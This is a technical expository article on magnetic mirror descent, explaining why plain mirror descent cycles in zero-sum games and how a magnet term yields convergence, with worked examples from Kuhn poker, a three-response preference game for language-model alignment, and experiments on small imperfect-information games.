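# Magnetic mirror descent: from imperfect-information games to preference alignment

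## Games, equilibria and why plain mirror descent circles

Magnetic mirror descent is a learning rule for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The learner plays against itself and, after each round, shifts probability toward the actions that scored highest. Each update keeps the new policy near the current one and also pulls it toward a second, separately chosen policy called the magnet. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proposed the rule for games with hidden information, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) later applied it to fine-tuning language models on human preferences. In both papers, the rule is meant to correct a fault in plain mirror descent, an older method whose successive policies circle the solution of a game without settling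 on it.

### Hidden cards and mixed policies

Kuhn poker, Harold Kuhn's simplified version of poker, uses three cards: a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The players may then check or bet one more chip, and a player who faces a bet may fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player with the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the King or the Jack, and so must act with the same probabilities in both cases. Kuhn poker is therefore a game of imperfect information, unlike chess, where both players see the whole board.

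A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation that the player can tell apart. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. In Kuhn poker, every equilibrium involves choosing some actions at random. For example, if the second player holds the Jack and the first player has checked, a bet by the second player is a bluff. The first player could safely fold the Queen to any bet if the second player never bluffed, and could profit by calling with the Queen if the second player always did. In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the Jack one time in three, and the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

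Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. In 2015, a University of Alberta group essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em with a program called Cepheus. Its exploitability is 0.000986 big blinds per game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), so even a perfect counter-strategy would win almost nothing from it. Some papers instead report the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

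### A game between two answers

Fine-tuning a language model can take the same form. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) start with a trained preference model, whose output they interpret as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for a given prompt. In the preference game, two policies each answer the prompt, and each receives a payoff equal to the probability that its answer is preferred. The payoffs sum to one, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing the players' incentives. Neither player has private information and each moves only once, but the game is difficult because the number of possible responses is enormous.

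The game is also symmetric, because both sides choose from the same responses under the same rules. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this symmetry to prove that one policy playing against itself is enough. Two copies of a language model that start out equal face the same payoffs and make the same update, so they stay equal and there is no need to keep both in memory.

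The more common practice is to train a reward model, which scores every response, and then maximize the score. Scores rank responses from best to worst, but the pooled preferences of many people may not form a ranking, even when each person's do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox. One third of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

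How often cycles occur depends heavily on what one assumes about people's preferences. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. If at least three labelers draw their rankings at random and no response is too heavily favored in the draw, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of responses. Real responses to a prompt probably don't fit these assumptions well, since some are plainly bad. A cycle among mediocre responses is also harmless. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, and the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. They prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when some response beats every other, so a cycle matters for learning only if it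 is among the top responses.

When pooled preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium reflects the population differently from a reward model. Munos and colleagues describe such a cycle among three types of people in nearly equal numbers. The reward-maximizing policy always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the mix of people switches it to a different one. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time, and the same change shifts it only slightly.

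### The three-response game

The running example is a cycle of three responses with nothing above it. A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.7. After subtracting one half, the payoffs to the response in each row are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

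These numbers could not come from pooling people with consistent rankings. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so among such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.3. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the limit in an equivalent form, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, and in this example the left side is 1.3. A preference model could still output these numbers, because training on pairwise comparisons does not by itself enforce the limit. Unequal numbers are useful here because they move the equilibrium away from the uniform policy, which will be the starting point.

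To find the equilibrium, suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against it, A earns 0.4b − 0.2c, B earns 0.2c − 0.4a, and C earns 0.2a − 0.2b. If the equilibrium uses all three responses, all three must earn the same against it, because a player would otherwise drop the worst one. In a symmetric zero-sum game that common amount is zero. So c = 2b, c = 2a and a = b, and the equilibrium is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). C gets half the probability, even though A has the most lopsided win, because that win makes A tempting to play and C beats A.

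### Plain mirror descent

Mirror descent approaches a game by limited corrections, so it needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. For probabilities the usual choice is the KL divergence:

KL(p, r) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / r(y) )

It is zero only when p and r are equal, and it grows without limit as r withdraws probability from something that p uses. Let q_t(y) be the payoff to response y against the current policy π_t, that is, the probability that y beats a response drawn from π_t, minus one half. Mirror descent picks the policy with the highest expected q_t after a deduction of 1/η times its KL divergence from π_t. The step size η sets how far one update may go. This maximization has an exact solution:

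π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η q_t(y) )

The sign ∝ means equality after rescaling the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one. Responses that win more than average against the current policy gain probability, and the others lose it. This update is also called Hedge or multiplicative weights.

Reasonable as the rule looks, in a symmetric game whose equilibrium π* uses every response it never brings the policy closer to π* in KL divergence. The proof needs two facts. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the average of q_t under π_t is zero. The average of q_t under π* is zero as well: Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, include a proof that every response earns the same against an equilibrium of this kind, here zero, so π_t gains nothing against π* and π* gains nothing against π_t. Then:

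KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η q_t(y)) − η Σ_y π*(y) q_t(y) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η q_t(y))

log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η q_t(y)) ≥ η Σ_y π_t(y) q_t(y) = 0

The first line comes from taking logarithms of the update. The second follows from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. Equality holds only when all responses have the same expected payoff against π_t, which means π_t is an equilibrium. From any other starting point, the divergence grows at every step. In the three-response game it grows without bound, because the increase per step has a positive minimum over all policies whose divergence lies between the starting value and any fixed upper limit. The policy therefore ends up near the boundary, where at least one response has almost no probability.

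Suppose η = 5 and the starting policy is uniform. Against that policy, A earns 1/15, B earns −1/15 and C earns 0, so the first update multiplies their probabilities by 1.396, 0.717 and 1 before rescaling. The table shows the policy after further updates.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.059 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
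| 2 | 0.493 | 0.124 | 0.383 | 0.139 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.852 | 0.349 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.744 | 0.227 | 0.660 | 0.252 |
| 13 | 0.765 | 0.214 | 0.021 | 1.335 | 0.110 |

A rises first because the uniform policy answers B often enough for A to do well. Once A is common, C does well against it, and then B does well against C. After thirteen updates A is again the most likely answer, but the policy is much farther from the equilibrium than before. After ten updates, an opponent who always answers A would win 75% of comparisons against the policy.

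Exploitability falls at the first update while the KL divergence rises, so it does not climb steadily. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that a small KL divergence from equilibrium forces a small duality gap, but the converse does not hold, since a policy can be hard to exploit and still be some way from equilibrium. The proof therefore rules out convergence to π*, but does not show that every update makes the policy easier to beat.

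A smaller step size reduces the outward drift but does not stop the circling. For small η, each update increases the KL divergence from equilibrium by roughly η²/2 times the variance of q_t under the current policy. Halving η cuts the drift per update to about a quarter, but the policy then needs about twice as many updates to go once around, so the drift per lap only halves. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift vanishes but the policy still circles. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes this continuous-time motion, which keeps a constant KL divergence from an equilibrium that uses every action. Actual updates only approximate that motion, as *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) points out, and the conservation argument fails for them, so the policy spirals outward.

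The same behavior occurs in Matching Pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. *Hedging in games* (2020) shows that the two players' combined KL divergence reaches 20 within on the order of 1/η² steps. At that distance, at least one player plays one side of the coin with probability below one in a billion. With ordinary squared distance in place of KL divergence, mirror descent becomes projected gradient descent ascent, which, as Sokota and colleagues note, diverges or cycles at any positive step size.

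The formula above uses exact expected payoffs, but language-model training has to estimate them from sampled responses, which makes the problem worse. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a version in which each player samples an action, then updates using the payoff of each of their possible actions against the opponent's sampled one. A policy that starts exactly at equilibrium stays there when payoffs are exact, but leaves when actions are sampled. In two-player games, the players end up spending almost all their time on nearly deterministic policies. Language-model training provides less information than this setting, because it doesn't reveal the payoff of every possible response.

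### The average and the last iterate

The last iterate is the most recent policy that a learning process has produced. The average of all its policies does converge to equilibrium play when the step sizes are suitably small. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average's distance from equilibrium is at most twice the learner's average regret (its shortfall per round against the best fixed policy in hindsight), which goes to zero. But using that average means storing many language models and drawing each answer from one of them, which Wang and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. Averaging the networks' weights into a single model is not equivalent, because it does not average the probabilities they produce.

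The average policy can be much harder to exploit than an individual policy, even in a tiny game. In the three-response example, the best response to the average of the first thirteen policies wins only about 53% of comparisons, while the best response to one of those policies wins 75%. Wang and colleagues also plot the duality gap of standard deep reinforcement learning methods in Kuhn poker and find that the last iterate converges poorly there too.

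One remedy is to keep mirror descent but change the payoffs it uses. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces q_t with 2q_t − q_{t−1}, which extrapolates the latest change in payoffs. Its last iterate converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, but convergence can be extremely slow. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, when the equilibrium uses every action, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This is a problem for language models, because their equilibria may well spread small probabilities over a great many responses. Magnetic mirror descent instead leaves q_t unchanged and adds the pull toward the magnet.

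## Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet in small poker games

Sokota and colleagues add one term to plain mirror descent. The new policy is the policy π that maximizes

Σ_y π(y) q_t(y) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The first and last terms are those of plain mirror descent, with y now standing for a response to a prompt or, in poker, an action. The new middle term penalizes distance from the magnet ρ, weighted by the temperature α. The last term has the same form but penalizes distance from π_t, which changes with every update. Because ρ stays fixed, the pull toward it continues throughout training.

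The maximization again has an exact solution, which costs no more to compute than a plain mirror descent update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) ρ(y)^{αη} exp( η q_t(y) ) ]^{1/(1+αη)}

Setting α to zero gives plain mirror descent. For positive α, the new log-probability of y is, apart from the rescaling, a weighted average of its log-probabilities under the current policy and the magnet, plus η/(1+αη) times its payoff. If αη = 0.25, the current policy gets 80% of the weight and the magnet 20%, so a payoff from ten updates ago keeps only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original influence. In plain mirror descent, old payoffs never fade, because a response's log-probability accumulates all its past payoffs. This explains much of the circling in the three-response game, where A's log-probability still includes its payoffs from the period when B was common, long after C has become common and A has started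 to lose.

When the magnet is the uniform policy, ρ(y) is the same for every y, so it cancels in the rescaling. KL(π, ρ) is then a constant minus the entropy of π, so the pull toward the magnet is equivalent to the entropy bonus that many reinforcement-learning methods already use. Any other magnet must give some probability to every action the policy might need, since an action with ρ(y) = 0 has zero probability after a single update.

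### Plain mirror descent on a different payoff

Rearranging the closed form gives a second description of the same update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η̄ [ q_t(y) − α log( π_t(y)/ρ(y) ) ] ), where η̄ = η/(1+ηα)

Magnetic mirror descent is plain mirror descent with a smaller step size and a modified payoff. The modification lowers the payoff of actions that the current policy uses more than the magnet does and raises the payoff of those it uses less. Sokota and colleagues prove this equivalence for every distance measure their method allows, so it can be implemented by changing the payoffs in existing mirror descent code. The effective step η̄ stays below 1/α. As η grows very large, the update approaches ρ(y) exp(q_t(y)/α), which is the best reply to the current policy when the penalty for leaving the magnet is included.

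Mirror descent can settle down on this payoff because the modified game has a different solution. In the regularized equilibrium π_α, each action's probability satisfies

π_α(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( q_α(y)/α )

where q_α(y) is the payoff to y against π_α itself.

Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium when the magnet is uniform. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to model players who choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best.

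For a preference game, the equilibrium condition also gives the exact exploitability of π_α. Taking logarithms shows that q_α(y) equals α log(π_α(y)/ρ(y)) plus a constant, and the constant follows from the fact that a policy earns zero on average against itself. The most that an opponent can gain is therefore

max_y q_α(y) = α [ max_y log( π_α(y)/ρ(y) ) − KL(π_α, ρ) ]

The bracket is the largest log-ratio minus the average log-ratio, so it is zero only when π_α equals ρ. A fixed magnet that gives every response some probability therefore leads to a Nash equilibrium only if the magnet is itself one, as the uniform policy is in Rock-Paper-Scissors. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning in games with hidden information, describes the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent as bounded away from zero in the long run. When such a magnet is not an equilibrium, reaching one requires moving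 the magnet or lowering the temperature.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Sokota and colleagues concerns the last iterate and assumes that the game is monotone and L-smooth. A game is monotone if, whenever both players switch from one pair of policies to another, the changes in payoffs do not, on balance, favor the actions that gained probability. One-shot zero-sum games are always monotone because the two players' contributions cancel exactly. L-smoothness limits how fast payoffs can change as policies change. If the distance between two policies is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, L is the largest absolute payoff in the table.

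Under these assumptions, the regularized equilibrium is unique, and any step size η ≤ α/L² guarantees that

KL(π_α, π_t) ≤ ( 1/(1+ηα) )^t KL(π_α, π_0)

In a game with two different players, the divergence is the sum of the two players' divergences. The theorem also covers other distance measures, including squared distance, if they are curved enough and the equilibrium lies in the interior of the set where they are differentiable. KL divergence meets both conditions in one-shot games with a uniform magnet.

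The proof is short for a policy playing against itself in a preference game. Because π_{t+1} maximizes the objective, the divergence from equilibrium after the update obeys what optimization theorists call the three-point inequality. With KL divergence and positive probabilities it holds as an equality:

KL(π_α, π_{t+1}) = KL(π_α, π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) + η Σ_y [π_{t+1}(y) − π_α(y)] [q_t(y) − α log(π_{t+1}(y)/ρ(y))]

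The payoffs q_t in the last term are out of date, since they describe play against π_t and the opponent has now moved to π_{t+1} as well. Suppose for a moment that the up-to-date payoffs q_{t+1} stood in their place. The game is zero-sum, so the payoffs would cancel, and only the effect of the magnet would remain:

Σ_y [π_{t+1}(y) − π_α(y)] [q_{t+1}(y) − α log(π_{t+1}(y)/ρ(y))] = −α [ KL(π_{t+1}, π_α) + KL(π_α, π_{t+1}) ]

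Both divergences on the right are positive, so the magnet always pulls inward. What is left is the error from using old payoffs. Smoothness limits the change in payoffs to L times the distance between π_t and π_{t+1}. Two standard inequalities then apply: a product ab is at most a²/2 + b²/2, and half the squared distance between two policies is at most their KL divergence. Together they give

η Σ_y [π_{t+1}(y) − π_α(y)] [q_t(y) − q_{t+1}(y)] ≤ KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) + η²L² KL(π_{t+1}, π_α)

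The first divergence on the right cancels the −KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) in the three-point equation. After collecting terms,

(1+ηα) KL(π_α, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_α, π_t) − (ηα − η²L²) KL(π_{t+1}, π_α)

The step-size condition η ≤ α/L² makes the bracket nonnegative, so the final term can only tighten the bound. Dividing by 1+ηα gives the rate. When α = 0, which is plain mirror descent, no positive step size satisfies the condition.

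In a preference game, no payoff exceeds 1/2 after the subtraction, so L = 1/2 is always safe and the step limit is η ≤ 4α. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a step limit of 4α/(1+4α²) for mirror descent on the regularized payoff. Substituting η = 4α into η̄ = η/(1+ηα) gives the same limit, and the convergence rates also match.

### The three-response game with a uniform magnet

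The largest payoff in the running example is 0.4. At α = 0.2 the theorem allows η = 0.2/0.16 = 1.25. Then 1+ηα = 1.25, so each update multiplies the bound on the divergence by 1/1.25 = 0.8. The table starts from the lopsided policy that plain mirror descent reached after thirteen updates.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from regularized equilibrium | Bound from the theorem | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
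| 0 | 0.765 | 0.214 | 0.021 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.189 | 0.044 | 0.631 | 0.715 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.238 | 0.125 | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.170 | 0.405 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| 13 | 0.378 | 0.200 | 0.422 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Limit | 0.372 | 0.239 | 0.389 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |

The policy still rotates, with B falling to 0.143 before recovering, but it now spirals inward. Exploitability rises slightly at the first update even though the divergence falls. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds only the distance from the regularized equilibrium.

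An opponent who always answers C wins about 52.7% of comparisons against the limiting policy. This is less than the 56.7% an opponent can win against the uniform policy, but more than the 50% an opponent can win against the Nash equilibrium of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The limiting policy is also not closer to the equilibrium on every answer. It gives A a probability of 0.372, which is farther from 0.25 than the magnet's 0.333.

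A lower temperature brings the limit closer to the Nash equilibrium but lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence to that limit. The next table uses the largest step size that the theorem allows at each temperature.

| Temperature α | Step size η | Factor per update | Updates to halve the bound | Regularized equilibrium (A, B, C) | Best responder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 0.138 | under 1 | (0.353, 0.310, 0.337) | 55.7% |
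| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.800 | about 3 | (0.372, 0.239, 0.389) | 52.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.3125 | 0.985 | about 45 | (0.299, 0.220, 0.481) | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.9994 | about 1,100 | (0.259, 0.242, 0.499) | 50.3% |

At the largest allowed step, ηα equals α²/L², so for small α the number of updates needed to shrink the bound by a given factor grows as L²/α². Halving the temperature roughly quadruples that number, because it halves both the pull toward the magnet and the largest allowed step.

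The theorem's bound on the convergence rate is loose. Close to the regularized equilibrium, the update is approximately linear, so its convergence rate can be computed directly. At α = 0.05 and η = 0.3125, the divergence in the example actually halves about every 24 updates. With η near 2.5, eight times the theorem's limit, it halves about every 6. But even with the best step size at each temperature, the number of updates needed still grows roughly as 1/α² when α is small. In the linear calculation, each update then multiplies the divergence by 1/(1+α²/s²), where s measures how fast the policy circulates and is about 0.14 here. The theorem's factor has the same form, with 0.4 in place of 0.14.

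The choice of magnet matters as well as the temperature. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) bounds how far a regularized equilibrium can lie from its magnet. If the magnet's exploitability is ε and the temperature is α, the two players' divergences from the magnet sum to at most ε/α. The exploitability of the regularized equilibrium is then at most ε plus the largest payoff times √(4ε/α). A magnet that is hard to exploit therefore cannot lead to a highly exploitable equilibrium unless the temperature is very low.

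The bound is loose for a poor magnet. In the example, the same argument limits each player's divergence from the uniform magnet to at most 0.33 at α = 0.2, but the actual divergence is 0.02. The bound also gets worse as α falls, even though the equilibria in the table get better. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) cites a result that is more useful at low temperatures. It shows that, for an entropy-type penalty, the exploitability of the regularized equilibrium is at most proportional to the temperature.

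### Two forms for games with several moves

A preference game ends after one move each, but a poker player may act several times in a hand. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, checks with probability 0.8, and calls a later bet with probability 0.5. Against an opponent who always bets after a check, the player checks and then calls with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Expected payoffs contain such products, so they are not linear in the probabilities at the separate decision points, and the theorem does not apply directly to those probabilities.

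The sequence form avoids the problem by changing the variables. It gives each action a weight equal to the probability that the player makes all of their own choices up to and including that action. The player above gives "check" a weight of 0.8 and "check, then call" a weight of 0.4. Dividing the second weight by the first recovers the probability of calling. Each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own weights, as in a one-shot game. The payoff table now also includes the chance of each deal. In Kuhn poker, each of the six deals has probability 1/6 and a player can lose at most two chips, so the largest entry is 1/3.

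The penalty has to change along with the variables, so Sokota and colleagues use dilated entropy, which weights the entropy at each decision point by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there. With this penalty and a uniform magnet, the two players' policies converge to the quantal response equilibrium at an exponential rate. Sokota and colleagues describe this as the first such result for sequential games by a method that uses only first derivatives. Each update has a closed form, which a program computes from the last decision points back to the start of the game.

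The step-size limit is less explicit here. The proof needs dilated entropy to be curved enough relative to the distance between policies, and Sokota and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that a positive curvature constant exists, without computing it. If that constant is μ, the argument above requires η ≤ μ²α/L². They used η = α/L² in their experiments.

The behavioral form keeps the ordinary probabilities and applies the closed-form update separately at every decision point. The payoff q_t(y) becomes the action value, the expected result of taking action y at that point and then continuing with the current policies. This looks much more like standard reinforcement learning, because a neural network can output the action probabilities at the current decision point and a program can estimate action values by playing hands to the end, without handling the whole game tree.

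The equilibrium for the behavioral form is generally slightly different from the one for the sequence form. The sequence form converges to the quantal response equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a complete plan for every situation before play starts. In the behavioral form, any policy that the update leaves unchanged is an agent quantal response equilibrium, in which each decision point satisfies the condition by itself, as if a different agent controlled it. More importantly, identifying these fixed points does not prove that the update converges to one, and Sokota and colleagues list convergence of the behavioral form as an open problem.

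### Tests against known equilibria

Sokota and colleagues tested the theory on four one-shot games, each a single turn from a two-player variant of No-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. Two games had 50 actions per player, one had 4 per player, and one had 35 for one player and 43 for the other. The payoffs came from an existing value function and lay between 0 and 1, so the theorem allowed η = α. The researchers computed the quantal response equilibria with a separate solver and compared magnetic mirror descent with two other algorithms that have exponential convergence guarantees, each at its largest permitted step size.

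All three algorithms converged exponentially, and faster at higher temperatures. Magnetic mirror descent needed the fewest payoff queries. All three also converged faster with step sizes above the limits in their theorems, as the linear calculation for the three-response game would suggest.

A second set of tests gave each player only the reward from one sampled action per round. An unbiased estimate of the payoffs divides that reward by the probability of the action and sets every other action's payoff to zero, so rare actions produce very large estimates. The theorem does not cover this case. With step sizes that shrank over time, all three algorithms still moved toward the equilibrium on average over 30 runs. Magnetic mirror descent compared favorably at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.5 one of the other two did better in every game except the smallest. Replacing the unbiased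 estimates with running averages of past rewards appeared to speed up convergence, even though the averages are biased. This is encouraging for using the method with neural networks, whose value estimates are also biased.

The sequential tests used four games:

| Game | What is hidden | Decision histories |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | One card from a three-card deck | 54 |
| 2x2 Abrupt Dark Hex | The positions of the opponent's stones | 471 |
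| 4-Sided Liar's Dice | The opponent's die | 8,176 |
| Leduc poker | One card from a six-card deck | 9,300 |

Sokota and colleagues used Gambit, a standard game-theory program, to compute the quantal response equilibria of Kuhn poker and Dark Hex. Magnetic mirror descent on the sequence form approached these equilibria exponentially fast. Liar's Dice and Leduc poker were too large for Gambit on their hardware, so they measured how much each player could still gain in the regularized game by changing strategy. This gap is zero only at the equilibrium, and it also shrank exponentially.

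Sokota and colleagues then ran the behavioral form on the same four games with a smaller step size, η = α/10. It approached the agent quantal response equilibrium in every game and at every temperature tested. Its distance to the equilibrium did not fall at every update, but it declined roughly exponentially over long stretches. This is good evidence that the method converges in small games with exact action values, though it doesn't show how the method behaves when those values have to be estimated. They also found that a constant low temperature was enough to produce policies with low exploitability.

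*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately tests KLENT, an algorithm that combines the same two penalties. In a small counting game whose quantal response equilibrium can be calculated backward from the end, KLENT converged to that equilibrium at α = 1. This is an easier test than poker because the backward calculation depends on the players having no private information.

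### What later work proved for policy gradients

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar looked for a guarantee that would still hold when values are estimated from sampled hands. One difficulty is that earlier proofs for sequential games rely on counterfactual values, which multiply an action value by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to that point. Estimating such a value from a sampled hand requires dividing by the probability that the player's own choices led there, and the result can be enormous when that probability is tiny. Their algorithm, QFR, also multiplies the action value by the player's own probability, so the result of a sampled hand estimates the quantity directly, without division.

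QFR's penalty, the bidilated regularizer, weights each decision point by the probability that all players and chance together bring play there, whereas dilated entropy uses only the player's own probability of getting there. QFR also forces a minimum amount of exploration. In the theory, it uses larger step sizes at later decision points, so that early decisions stay nearly fixed while later ones adapt.

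With these changes, they proved best-iterate convergence to a regularized equilibrium. With high probability, at least one of T policies has a divergence from the equilibrium of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is weaker than last-iterate convergence, because finding the good policy requires measuring exploitability regularly. In tests on the same four games, with 100 runs each and sampled hands, QFR reached lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent in all four. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar credit its optimistic updates, which are meant to anticipate the next payoffs. These runs used the same step size at every decision point, which the theorem doesn't allow, so they don't test the proof directly.

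Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, obtained a last-iterate guarantee. Their argument uses the fact that payoffs are well behaved in the sequence form, but not in the ordinary probabilities. If every decision point has at least a minimum chance of being reached, small changes in the sequence form correspond to limited changes in the policy, and the good behavior carries over. With the bidilated regularizer added, a policy that is far from optimal then always has a large gradient, so gradient steps cannot stall there.

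To guarantee that minimum chance, each player occasionally picks one of their own decision points at random and plays the actions that lead toward it. The players also take turns updating, and one learns faster than the other. Kalogiannis and Farina prove that three versions of this method reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, using a number of updates and sampled hands polynomial in the game's size and the required accuracy. One version uses natural policy gradients. Its update, like that of magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet, raises the current probabilities to a power slightly below one and multiplies them by an exponential of the action values.

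Their comparison table lists magnetic mirror descent as having no proof of convergence in sequential games. This is true of the behavioral form with action values, but the sequence form has a proof. Kubicek and colleagues cite the new theorems as extending the earlier guarantees to behavioral policies. But the extension depends on alternating updates, forced exploration and the bidilated regularizer, and the behavioral form that Sokota and colleagues tested uses none of these.

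## Moving the magnet or lowering the temperature to reach the Nash equilibrium

With a fixed uniform magnet and α = 0.2, the policy in the three-response game settles where an opponent can win 52.7% of comparisons, however long training runs. Lowering the temperature during training removes this error by weakening the pull toward the magnet. Moving the magnet keeps the pull at full strength but changes the policy it pulls toward. Sokota and colleagues tried both methods on their four small sequential games. They did not prove that either method converges, and they list both proofs as future work.

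### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature over time is called annealing. Sokota and colleagues lowered both the temperature and the step size in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. The table lists the constants they chose, so an entry of 5 means 5/√t.

| Game | η, plain | α, plain | η, weighted | α, weighted | η, sampled | α, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 50 |
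| 2x2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 50 |
| 4-Sided Liar's Dice | 2 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| Leduc poker | 1 | 5 | 500 | 10 | 1 | 300 |

All three versions use the behavioral form, which updates the action probabilities at each decision point separately. The weighted version multiplies the step size at a decision point by the probability that play gets there. Play rarely reaches the later points of Leduc poker, which is why that version needs such a large constant. The sampled version plays out one hand and updates only the decision points reached in that hand.

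A one-shot game with payoffs no larger than 1 shows why this schedule is reasonable. With both constants equal to 1, η never exceeds the theorem's limit of α/L², and update t multiplies the bound on the divergence by 1/(1+1/t). Over the first T updates these factors multiply to 1/(T+1), which approaches zero as T grows, even though each update shrinks the bound by a smaller proportion than the last. Proving convergence is difficult because the regularized equilibrium changes with the temperature, and the theorem for a fixed temperature does not show that the policy keeps up.

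Sokota and colleagues compared the results with those of the standard poker solvers. At every decision point, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. CFR+ also resets negative totals to zero, so an action that starts to do well is soon played again. The classical guarantees for both apply to the average policy.

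The last iterate of annealed magnetic mirror descent kept improving in all four games, on average at rates comparable to CFR's, though CFR+ did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 updates, while an earlier regularized method by Pérolat and colleagues had taken 200,000.

In the one-shot Diplomacy games, the step size stayed at 0.1 while the temperature fell as 1/(5√t). The step size exceeds the theorem's limit from the fifth update onward, but the policies improved anyway. CFR tended to lead in short runs, and magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up in longer ones.

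The results changed with sampling, and a sampled version of CFR generally did better than magnetic mirror descent in the four sequential games. The comparison was uneven because CFR mixed 60% uniform play into the policy it sampled from, which keeps the payoff estimates bounded. Magnetic mirror descent sampled from its own policy, without that protection.

### A magnet that trails the policy

In the other experiment the temperature stayed at α = 1 and the step size at η = 0.1, and the magnet followed the policy slowly:

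ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y)^{0.95} π_{t+1}(y)^{0.05}

The magnet's log-probabilities are therefore a moving average of the policy's, and an old policy's influence on that average halves about every 14 updates. Moving the magnet used the same three constants in all four games, while annealing used different constants for different games.

A trailing magnet changes where the process can stop. If both policies stop moving, the magnet must equal the policy, and the closed-form update then requires exp(η q(y)) to be the same for every y. In a one-shot game, a stopping point that gives every action positive probability is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

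This version also appeared to converge in the tests, possibly much faster than annealing. One likely reason is that annealing can reduce the error only as fast as it lowers the temperature. The known bound on the exploitability of a regularized equilibrium is proportional to the temperature, so even if the policy tracked that equilibrium perfectly, the bound would guarantee only that its error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t.

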